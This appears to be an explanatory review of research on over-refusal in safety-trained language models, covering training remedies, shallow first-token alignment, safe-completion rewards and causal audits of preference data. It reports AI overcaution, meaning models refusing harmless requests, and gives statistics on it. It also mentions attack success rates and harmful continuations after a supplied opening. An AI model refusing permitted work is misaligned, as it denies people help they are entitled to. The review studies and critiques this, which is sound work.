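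The team used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful prompts this way and kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it. They then paraphrased the triggers at three levels, each further from the original. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed refused under 4% of the triggers. After training with 80% of the loss weight on harmless examples, it refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of the loosest paraphrases. Refusals therefore spread most to prompts that resemble the training prompts.

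The hidden-state evidence supports the same conclusion. For each harmless test prompt, Xue and colleagues took the model's activations at the last token and found the most similar triggers, using cosine similarity averaged over the fifteenth layer onward. Prompts the model refused were closer to the triggers than prompts it answered. This is a correlation, and the model had trained only on harmful prompts, an extreme setting in which over-refusal is common.

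The remedy is to train the model on the triggers themselves, paired with helpful answers. Refusal data lack such examples, where the same wording has a harmless intent. The team compared 248 of them with about 22,000 generic examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Results for the Llama 3 model are in percent.

| Test | Before safety training | With generic examples | With trigger examples |
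| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals, ordinary dialogue (Koala) | 5 | 57 | 21 |
| Refusals, hard look-alikes (OR-Bench) | 17 | 99.9 | 59 |
| Refusals, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0 | 96 | 1 |
| Attack success, Sorry-Bench | 86 | 1 | 8 |
| Attack success, HEx-PHI | 85 | 0 | 2 |

The trigger examples helped a great deal but made the model somewhat less safe. The loss of safety was larger with reinforcement learning than with supervised training, and attack success on Sorry-Bench rose from 8% with generic examples to 25% with triggers. The paper says that refusals fell below the level of the untrained model, but its results show this on only a few tests. The comparison is also generous, because a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems has broken down in a way that deployed models have not. Both measures count refusal keywords, so they can miss refusals in unusual words.

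When the team built the harmless examples from looser, second-level paraphrases, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% and attack success on Sorry-Bench fell from 8% to 3%. Closely matched examples reduce over-refusal more, but they also weaken refusal of the harmful prompts they resemble.

### Contrastive refinement

Changing the examples leaves the model's representation of the prompts as it was. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, change the representation first. They start from a general fact about gradient training. A step that makes a refusal more likely for prompt x also makes it more likely for another prompt x′, roughly in proportion to a similarity K:

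change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K is large for two prompts when the same weight changes move the model's outputs for both. The team estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. K was particularly high between harmful prompts and look-alikes, and stayed high throughout safety training. In three models, refusals of both rose together during training.

Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR) adds a stage before ordinary safety training. This stage uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble them, without any answers. A contrastive loss pulls together the middle-layer activations of prompts from the same group and pushes the two groups apart, while the later layers stay frozen.

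For Qwen2.5-7B, compliance on OR-Bench's look-alike prompts rose from 0.34 to 0.71, while the share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell from 0.95 to 0.94. For LLaMA-3-8B, compliance rose from 0.59 to 0.85 and the share of safe replies fell from 0.93 to 0.91. A better comparison is with models that were given the same look-alikes as extra examples in ordinary training. Their compliance reached only 0.53 for Qwen and 0.59 for LLaMA, so the contrastive stage added something beyond the extra data. Results on XSTest are higher still, but the training look-alikes came from XSTest.

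DCR lowered LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge, from 0.45 to 0.39. An automatic judge preferred the DCR model's answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained model only 46% of the time. Lu and colleagues expected some loss of knowledge, because the contrastive stage does little to preserve it.

A follow-up explains why correct labels on look-alikes may not be enough. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, consider the margin by which a model favours refusing a harmless prompt, log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer). A small training step on harmful prompts changes this margin by approximately

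learning rate × (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harmful

Here g_harmful is the average gradient from the harmful examples. The other two are the gradients that training on the harmless prompt would produce with a refusal and with a helpful answer as the target. The margin grows if g_harmful aligns better with the refusal gradient than with the answer gradient, as it did in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful examples' gradients were also similar and lay mostly along a few directions, so they added up, while those of the look-alikes were scattered.

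The proposed method, GOAL, removes those few directions from the look-alikes' gradients and adds a contrastive loss. Chen and colleagues report that it reduces over-refusal, with a relative improvement of up to 14% over the next-best method and about the same safety. Harmful prompts and look-alikes were easy to tell apart at layer 13 of the same model but overlapped more in deeper layers. Some over-refusal may therefore occur because the deeper layers partly lose this distinction, although the evidence is a two-dimensional picture of the activations.

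### The first few tokens

In 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that a model can look safe after learning very little. They took base models, which have no safety training, and forced their answers to begin with a refusal. When the answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot," the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed by making that opening more likely.

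Researchers compared safety-trained models with their base versions on harmful answers and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. Safety training seemed mostly to change how answers begin, which they called shallow safety alignment. This makes models fragile, because little in the training stops a harmful answer once it has begun. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

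"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" attributes models' failure to recover from a harmful opening partly to their training data. People don't write examples that begin with harmful instructions and then turn into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for failing to recover from one.

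Preference pairs allow the same shortcut. The DPO score of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a large rise in the probability of "I'm sorry" can put a refusal ahead even if the probabilities of its other tokens hardly change. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a reason why both supervised training and DPO would lead to this shortcut in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the next tokens with confidence. Confident predictions produce small gradients, so the learning signal is concentrated at the start of the answer.

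Their proof assumes that the model is nearly certain about later tokens. In their measurements, the base models' confidence rose sharply after the first few positions but stayed well short of certainty, so the theory describes a tendency. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another reason: early tokens affect every later prediction, so they receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

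In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the safety training of current language models as shallow. Its design has the model write an assessment and a decision before replying, which spreads the changes from training across the assessment instead of concentrating them in the first tokens of the answer.

When a refusal opens the answer, the model commits to it with only the prompt to go on, which may be why superficial words in the prompt have so much influence. *Refuse without Refusal* varied the position of the refusal sentence and found less over-refusal when it came last, which fits this explanation. But delay alone was not enough, since adding "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts did not close the gap between models trained with and without the refusal sentence.

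### Rewarding safe completions

OpenAI's older safety training rewarded a model for refusing when the policy called for a refusal. How useful the refusal was had no bearing on that decision. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues replaced this with a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

In an example with invented scores, the unsafe answer to the fireworks prompt gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, the one-line refusal gets 0.1 and 1, and the safe, detailed answer gets 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The refusal still earns a higher reward than the unsafe answer, but a lower one than the safe, detailed answer, so training now includes the comparison that refusal data leave out. An answer can also help indirectly, through safe alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal, and the safety score falls gradually as violations become more severe.

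The written policy also changed, with the criterion shifting from whether a request sought advice on wrongdoing to whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. A question about how car thieves work can now get a broad overview, while a user who announces a plan to blow up a building gets a polite refusal.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two otherwise similar models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new training improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and left it about the same elsewhere, except for a small drop on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for benign and dual-use ones.

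Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the same two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's, although those two models differ in many other ways.

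The large gain on malicious prompts comes partly from the grading scale, which by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest score. Small gains on benign prompts suggest that safe completions did more to improve refusals than to prevent unnecessary ones. The controlled comparison changed the reward, the example answers and the instructions together, so it doesn't isolate the reward's effect. The new method also doesn't remove the stock phrase, since GPT-5's reply about fireworks opens with "Sorry—I can't help." No one has tested whether that opening still causes over-refusal in such a model.

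Later research has also largely moved toward explanations and safer alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations while the model writes, to change what its refusals contain without changing when it refuses.

### Over-refusal as a choice

Some over-refusal may be deliberate. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, c the loss from refusing a harmless request and C the loss from answering a harmful one. Refusing has the lower expected loss when p is greater than c / (c + C). If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a developer should have the model refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, and nearly all the requests refused near that threshold will be harmless.

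Developers do reason this way. Yuan and colleagues say the old binary policy suited early models that could not reason but is too blunt for later ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but kept those on virology and toxicology. Permissive models also carry a real risk. By September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

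A model can over-refuse because its threshold for refusing is too low or because it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening a model's internal refusal signal, which is something like lowering that threshold, raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at middle strengths. Beyond that point, extra caution mostly adds refusals of harmless prompts.

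*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation across 21 models between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they answered harmful ones (r = −0.032). If the models differed only in their refusal thresholds, those that refused more harmless prompts would answer fewer harmful ones. But Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still answered 11.7% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% and answered 0.3%. This shows that much of the over-refusal in some models doesn't make them safer. There may still be a tradeoff within each model, because differences in how well models tell harmful prompts from harmless ones can hide it. A developer who tests only for harmful output may not notice the over-refusal, since a safety classifier rates the refusal of a harmless prompt as safe, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out.

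This argument is therefore strongest for dual-use requests, such as detailed questions about viruses, where even a careful expert could not be sure of the user's intent. It does little to justify refusing the question about the balloon, which has no plausible harmful reading. In the refusal-sentence experiment, the training answers declined the same 256 harmful requests in every version of the data, so the policy on what to refuse never changed. Yet Llama's compliance on XSTest ranged from 0.39 to 0.80, a difference of about four in ten harmless prompts, solely because the training answers were worded differently.

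## Auditing a dataset for features that travel with safety

The researchers in the refusal-sentence experiment already suspected a specific feature. A developer with a hundred thousand preference pairs and no such suspicion first has to find out which features go with safety in that dataset. The developer can learn much of this before training by counting features in the pairs.

The developer also needs to know which output in each pair is safer. If labellers judged only safety, the developer can treat the chosen output as the safer one. If labellers judged overall quality, the chosen output may be the less safe one, so at least a sample of the pairs needs separate safety ratings.

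### The procedure

1. List candidate features. For text, these include length, refusal phrases, apologies, hedges, formatting and profanity. For images, they include sharpness and resolution. Reading a few hundred pairs usually adds some that nobody expected.
2. Measure each feature in both outputs and subtract. Leave out the prompt and any earlier conversation, which the two outputs share.
3. For a feature that an output either has or lacks, sort the pairs into four groups: both outputs have it, neither does, only the safer one does, or only the other one does.
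4. Repeat the counts for each type of prompt and each combination of source models. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), for example, many chosen answers come from large proprietary models, while rejected answers come mostly from smaller models and are more often short.
5. Train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, on the surface differences alone. Put the two outputs in random order, then check how often the classifier picks the chosen one in pairs it has not seen. Guessing would score 50%.

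The third step matters because overall rates can make a strong link between refusing and safety look weak. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs both outputs refuse 300 times, neither refuses 600 times, only the safer output refuses 80 times, and only the other refuses 20 times. The safer outputs refuse 38% of the time and the others 32%. But when exactly one output refuses, it is the safer one in 80% of cases. These 100 pairs contain all the direct evidence about refusing, and a developer should know how few of them provide overlap, which here comes only from the 20 pairs where the less safe output refuses.

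### Why equal averages can mislead

In the invented dataset below, chosen and rejected answers have exactly the same average length.

| Prompt type | Pairs | Mean words, chosen | Mean words, rejected | Pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 100 | 60 | 180 | 85 |
| Harmless | 100 | 180 | 60 | 15 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 120 | 100 |

Length predicts the label 85% of the time when the prompt type is known, even though it looks irrelevant in the bottom row. A language model is given the prompt, so it can learn to favour short answers to prompts that look dangerous and long answers to the rest. A classifier given only length would score 50% here and miss the pattern, so the fifth step should include the prompt type and let the effect of length vary with it.

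Differences can also cancel out within one prompt type. If the chosen answer is 20 words shorter in 80 pairs and 80 words longer in the other 20, the mean difference is zero, even though the shorter answer is chosen in 80% of pairs. An audit can catch this by counting how many pairs differ in each direction as well as averaging the differences.

Something similar seems to happen in HH-RLHF, the public Anthropic dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that its chosen answers average about 956 characters and its rejected ones 940, a mean difference within pairs of 16 characters, or 2.87 words. The paper also finds refusals in 72–73% of both chosen and rejected answers, and concludes that refusal alone does not introduce a strong bias.

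The totals probably describe whole conversations, because the paper's sample rows include the earlier turns. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of about 70 to 85 tokens for chosen answers, or about 300 characters at roughly four characters per token. The 16-character difference can still be right, because both sides of a pair share the earlier turns, which cancel in the subtraction. The refusal rates are harder to trust. About 73% of the pairs come from the helpfulness part, where typical topics are cooking, history and holidays. A refusal rate above 70% is implausible for single answers to such questions. If the detector was also run on whole conversations, one early refusal would have marked both sides of a pair as refusals.

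Chehbouni and colleagues' token counts suggest that chosen answers in HH-RLHF are longer on average than rejected ones in the helpfulness part but shorter in the harmlessness part, which makes the overall difference small. In the helpfulness part, chosen answers average 84.7 tokens and rejected ones 76.5, a gap of 8.2. In a version of the whole dataset without prompts that mention identity groups, the averages are 72.4 and 69.0, a gap of 3.4. If helpfulness pairs make up about three quarters of that version and kept their average gap, they alone would produce a difference of about 6 tokens. By this indirect estimate, chosen answers in the harmlessness pairs would have to be about 11 tokens shorter than rejected ones to bring the overall gap down to 3.4.

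Words in the prompt need a separate check, because both responses in a pair share the same prompt and comparing them can't reveal differences between prompts. Chehbouni and colleagues found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in prompts from the harmlessness part, while "old," "young" and "American" were more frequent in prompts from the helpfulness part. They then trained three older language models with DPO. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 large refused 92% of safe test prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people.

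Removing training prompts that contained any of 50 identity terms reduced GPT-2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 34% to 23%. Its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%, so part of the change was a general loss of caution. The filter helped a second model slightly and a third not at all. These data do show an association between identity terms and refusal, but it accounts for only some of the over-refusal.

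An audit can go out of date when a developer filters the data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examines methods that keep only the training examples with the largest estimated benefit to a model. In the full pool of human-labelled pairs, the shorter answer was chosen 40.3% of the time. Among the 10% of pairs that a method called TracIn kept, the figure was 80.6%. Two other selection methods produced 57.2% and 45.3%, and random selection produced 39.9%. TracIn changed no labels, but its selection turned a moderate preference for longer answers into a strong preference for shorter ones.

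### How much surface features predict

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, developed a formal version of the surface-classifier test. They measure how many bits of usable information a feature provides about the label:

usable information = uncertainty without the feature − uncertainty with the feature

Uncertainty here is the average −log₂ probability that a trained model gives to the correct label. A balanced binary label starts with one bit of uncertainty, so a feature that predicts it perfectly provides one bit of information. The measure depends on the model, because a small model may not be able to use information that a larger one could. Zhang and colleagues mostly used T5-base, a small language model, and treated anything below 0.01 bits as negligible.

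They applied the test to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which ranks pairs of Reddit comments by upvotes. The full text provided 0.117 bits about which comment won, and the difference in length alone provided 0.066. These amounts correspond to predictors that are right about 70% and 65% of the time, respectively, with matching confidence. Length therefore provided more than half of the information a small model could learn from the text. In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, length provided 0.037 bits, equivalent to being right about 61% of the time.

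The results of this test can also differ between subgroups. The rarity of a comment's words provided only 0.006 bits across the Reddit data, but it exceeded the threshold in some specialist forums, such as those for science and car repair.

A feature can predict the label without being a nuisance. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, profanity provided some, but not all, of the available information about the label. Zhang and colleagues consider this desirable. They reason that a dataset in which profanity predicted nothing would probably be missing an important kind of harmful speech, while one in which it fully predicted the label would represent harm too simply.

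A high score also doesn't prove that training will give the feature weight. As in the earlier example with labeller mistakes, safety may explain the whole pattern. One way to check is to give a second classifier the safety ratings alone, then add the surface features. If the surface features barely improve its predictions, safety accounts for most of their link with the label. This check requires accurate safety ratings, because when the ratings are noisy, surface features can improve predictions by picking up some of safety's effect.

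Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, have the ratings needed for this comparison. Clinicians on an evaluation platform compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote them, and also rated the answers for harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities. The winning answers tended to be longer. For the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the researchers used different groups of features to predict the vote. The pseudo-R² in the table is the proportion by which each group reduces the prediction loss, compared with a model with no features.

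| Features used to predict the vote | Pseudo-R² |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy and harmlessness ratings | 0.551 |
| Length, rated clarity and rated completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusals and advice to seek care | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues stress that surface features predict slightly more than safety ratings, but the overlap between the two groups is more informative for an audit. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the figure by about 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by about 0.14. Each group predicts most of what the other predicts, so these votes alone give limited evidence about which group the clinicians were responding to.

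This "surface" group includes more than a program could count, because clarity and completeness are judgments about quality. The same clinician gave both the vote and the ratings, so a good overall impression could have raised all of them. The figure for refusals is tiny partly because refusals were rare. A feature that appears in only a few percent of answers can't explain many votes, even if it determines the vote in every comparison where it appears.

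The clinicians rated the winning answer no higher than the losing one for harmlessness in 46.0% of votes, and no higher for accuracy in 39.0%. Elhassan and colleagues describe such votes as carrying no positive safety signal. Most were ties, and the clinicians rated the winner lower for harmlessness in only 4.0% of votes and for accuracy in only 2.1%. When two answers tied on a measure, something other than that measure decided the vote, and a model trained on those pairs would learn from that instead.

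### Letting the data suggest the features

The tests so far start from a list of features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for features without one. The method converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active features at a time, then learns 32 features that describe these differences. About four are active in a typical pair.

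A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if that model's judgments match the feature's values. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. The first two stages don't use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying anyone to label the pairs.

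*What's In My Human Feedback?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers seven datasets, and the table gives results from three of them. LMArena collects votes from members of the public who compare two chatbots, and PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial subjects.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, percentage points | Share of pairs with the feature |
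| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Deflects or expresses uncertainty instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |

The two HH-RLHF rows suggest another reason why refusal rates could be almost equal in that dataset. Refusing a violent or illegal request helps an answer win, but deflecting usually makes it lose. Pooling these cases can largely cancel the two effects, much as it does the differences in length.

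The strongest feature in LMArena is a preference against refusals. The researchers confirmed that high values of this feature mark pairs in which one answer correctly refuses a toxic request and the other often complies. They reversed the labels of up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 reversed. Random guessing would score 25%. The "+37%" in the paper's abstract refers to this gain of 37 percentage points in the reward model's accuracy. It does not measure how safely a chatbot behaves. Accuracy on the other parts of the test did not change significantly.

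The relabelling experiment also shows that the labels found using the feature affected training, which a correlation alone could not show. In the reversed pairs, a refusal is preferred to an unsafe answer, as in the first pair of the fireworks example. Reversing them corrects the safety signal but may also teach the model to prefer stock refusals, so a developer who relabels pairs this way should repeat the audit and check for over-refusal.

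### The direction has to be measured

Whether the safer or preferred answer is the shorter one varies across these datasets. Chosen answers seem to be shorter in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and longer in its helpfulness part. Clinicians preferred longer answers and rarely considered them less safe than the alternative. On LMArena, refusals are often the safe choice but tend to lose.

Before choosing a correction for length, developers need to check whether the preferred answers tend to be shorter or longer in each dataset and for each prompt type. If they assume that safety data always favour brevity, they might reward longer answers. That could help with the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, but it would strengthen the existing preference for length in the clinical data.

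### What an audit cannot see

An audit that only compares the two outputs in each pair can miss flaws they share. Chehbouni and colleagues read roughly 4,200 chosen answers from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and classed only 11.8% as acceptable, meaning the assistant refused for safety reasons or gave a useful explanation. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the rejected answers.

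Counts within pairs would not reveal this, but it still affects training. After training on the full dataset, 20% of GPT-2's outputs contained the word "sorry", compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part alone. Some of these apologies were for not understanding the question. Someone therefore has to read a sample of chosen answers and judge each one on its own.

Features that nobody has named are harder to audit. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked a language model to give reasons for choosing either of two options, then grouped the reasons into named dimensions. For chatbot answers, 15 such dimensions captured about 6% of the variation in the embedding differences between answers, only 14% of what the best possible 15 directions would have captured. Much of the remaining variation may have no influence on anyone's preferences, but a model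 in training can still detect it.

Autoencoder features cover more of what predicts the label, but how much varies by dataset. Movva and colleagues' features gave 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The remaining 70% could be differences in quality that are hard to summarise, or nuisance features that neither the autoencoder nor a person has isolated. Auditing the dataset can't separate these, although tests on the trained reward model can reveal some of the features it has learned.

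## Deciding which differences to hold fixed

An audit identifies features that go with safety in a dataset, but counts alone don't explain why they do. If the safe answers are short because they come from one cautious model, a developer can break the link by changing where the answers come from. But if they are short because they leave out dangerous steps, breaking the link would misrepresent what an answer loses by being safe. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of changing something, offers rules for telling these cases apart.

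### Potential outcomes and a causal diagram

Causal inference begins with potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each treatment a person might receive. A patient in a drug trial has one potential outcome with the drug and another without it, but researchers observe only one. For preference data, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write L(x; y, y′) for the label a labeller would give prompt x with answers y and y′. To measure the effect of safety, one would keep x and y the same, pair y with an unsafe version of y′ and then with a safe one, and compare how often labellers prefer y′. Datasets rarely contain both comparisons, so researchers have to use other pairs in place of the missing one.

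A causal diagram helps to choose those other pairs. It has an arrow from each cause to its effect. A plausible diagram for safety data contains six items:

- Prompt type (harmful or harmless) has arrows to the safety, length and quality of the answers. It also has an arrow to the label if labellers judge harm on some prompts and helpfulness on others.
- Source model has arrows to safety, length and quality, because models have different habits.
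- Safety has an arrow to length, because leaving out dangerous steps shortens an answer, and an arrow to the label.
- Quality, meaning here the useful content apart from anything dangerous, has an arrow to length, because content takes up words, and an arrow to the label.
- Length has an arrow to the label if labellers care about it, or about the detail that fills the space.
- The label has no outgoing arrows.

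These arrows are assumptions. They come from knowing how someone collected the data, and the data alone can seldom confirm them.

### Common causes

Two features can be correlated because they share a cause, even if neither affects the other. Suppose the safe answers come from a cautious model that writes briefly, and the unsafe ones from a jailbroken model that writes at length. The safe answers will then be shorter even if making an answer safe doesn't shorten it. Taking both answers in a pair from the same model holds this cause fixed and removes the correlation it produces.

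Prompt type is also a common cause. A developer should compare pairs within each prompt type before pooling them, as the opposite length patterns in the two parts of HH-RLHF suggest.

Sometimes nobody has recorded the common cause. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a hidden variable, user engagement, that affects both the quality of an answer's content and its length. The simulated preferences depend only on content. The reward model measures length exactly and content with some error, so it gives length a positive weight. An adjusted model first removes the part of both the content measure and the preferences that length predicts, and ends with a length weight of about zero. That is correct in the simulation, but on real data the same adjustment would also discard any effect that length has on preferences.

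### Mediators

A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where applicants' gender may influence which department they apply to, and the department influences their chance of admission. Length is a mediator when an answer is shorter because it omits dangerous steps.

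Holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect. Suppose removing the dangerous steps adds 2 points to an answer's score but makes it 80 words shorter, and labellers deduct 0.01 points for each word lost because they want the detail. The total effect of safety is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points, so under the Bradley–Terry formula labellers prefer the safe answer 77% of the time. If the developer forces both answers to the same length, they prefer it 88% of the time. A reward model trained only on equal-length pairs would have no evidence of what labellers give up for safety.

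For this reason, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises researchers who are estimating a causal effect not to control for variables that the treatment can change. The textbook uses the term "controlled direct effect" for the effect that remains when the mediator is set to a chosen value.

Some developers do want the direct effect. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model compares a tested model's answers with a baseline model's, and this judge tends to favour longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats length as an undesirable mediator and estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Asking one version of GPT-4 to be concise or detailed moved its ordinary win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its corrected rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected rankings also agreed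 better with human votes. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they had the same length is a simplification. The correction suits a benchmark where a one-line request for more detail can raise a model's score, but not a comparison where one answer is shorter because it leaves out dangerous steps.

### Common effects

If two unrelated causes have a common effect, holding that effect fixed can create a link between them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates this with two unrelated diseases, either of which is enough to put someone in hospital. Among hospital patients, those with one disease are less likely to have the other, because a patient without the first must have been admitted for some other reason.

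In preference data, a developer who wants pairs that differ only in safety can easily make this mistake by choosing answers with equal overall ratings. If the rating counts both safety and detail, the safer answer in each pair must be the less detailed one, so the pairs are confounded. The developer can avoid this by matching answers on a rating of detail alone, made without regard to safety.

Filtering has a similar effect. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines researchers who test whether models' written reasoning is faithful, but only on problems the models answered correctly. It gives a formula for the resulting bias that applies to any filter:

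share with a feature after filtering − share before = Cov(has the feature, passes the filter) / P(passes the filter)

Suppose half of all answers are safe and half are detailed, with no link between the two, and a quality filter discards answers that are neither. Every safe answer passes, so 50% of the remaining safe answers are detailed. Unsafe answers pass only if they are detailed, so 100% of the remaining unsafe answers are detailed. After filtering, safe answers are less detailed on average than unsafe ones, although no writer gave up detail for safety.

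Some researchers deliberately select pairs in which helpfulness and safety conflict. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and keeps only pairs whose answers differ in severity of harm and in which the more helpful answer is not the safer one. This selection suits a test of a method for balancing the two aims, which is the paper's purpose. But a model trained on the same pairs would learn that safety and helpfulness are always opposed.

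In the diagram above, length is a common effect as well as a mediator, because both safety and quality influence it. If two answers are each 200 words long, the unsafe one might spend 80 words on dangerous steps and 120 on everything else, while the safe one spends all 200 on everything else. Labellers may then prefer the safe answer for its additional harmless content, so equal length is not a neutral default. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) notes this difficulty in mediation analysis generally, where isolating an effect can require holding the mediator fixed, which can itself introduce bias.

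### Two kinds of short answer

The fireworks prompt shows how to treat a length difference that has more than one cause. Suppose the unsafe answer has 200 words, a good safe answer that omits only the dangerous specifics has 120, and the one-line refusal has 8. The gap between the unsafe answer and the refusal then splits into two parts:

200 − 8 = (200 − 120) + (120 − 8) = 80 + 112

Making the response safe required cutting 80 words. The other 112 are missing because the writer stopped at a refusal. A developer should replace the refusal with the fuller safe answer, which removes the 112-word difference and keeps the 80-word one.

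If a developer pads the safe 120-word answer to 200 words and marks it as chosen, the label will reward padding along with safety. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the appeal of an answer into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which tends to grow with length. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But when the researchers repeated an answer three times, its win rate fell below 50%. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. In this experiment, longer answers won because they contained more information, which repetition doesn't add.

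A safe answer can still be as long as the unsafe one if it has enough useful advice to fill the space.

A safe answer may be short because safety requires it or because the writer gave up too early. To find out which, an editor can try to add useful material without making the answer less safe. Safety explains the length if nothing worthwhile can be added, but not if a paragraph of useful advice fits easily.

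Word counts cannot distinguish an answer that is merely short from one that is missing content. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the length correction raised it to 25.9% because it treated the losses as an effect of length. Limiting the weight given to length lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

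The safer answer is still 80 words shorter, so a model could learn some preference for brevity from this pair. Developers can counter that without distorting the pair by including others in which the safer answer is longer.

### The avoidable part and the real part

The trade-off between safety and helpfulness also has a real part, which is the helpfulness that even the best safe answer lacks, and an avoidable part, which is the further helpfulness lost when the safe answer in the dataset falls short of the best one. If a stranger asks for a private person's home address, nearly all of the trade-off is real, because the address is the entire request. The question about blowing up a balloon involves no real trade-off, and the fireworks prompt has both a real part and an avoidable one.

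OpenAI's safe-completion training provides the best evidence here that part of the trade-off is avoidable. Yuan and colleagues first used examples to teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. They then rewarded answers that were both safe and helpful. They tested this model and a refusal-trained model, otherwise trained alike, on 620 prompts related to biological risk. The two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Refusal training had therefore reduced helpfulness somewhat without improving safety. The comparison doesn't measure the unavoidable part of the trade-off, because both models still withheld dangerous details.

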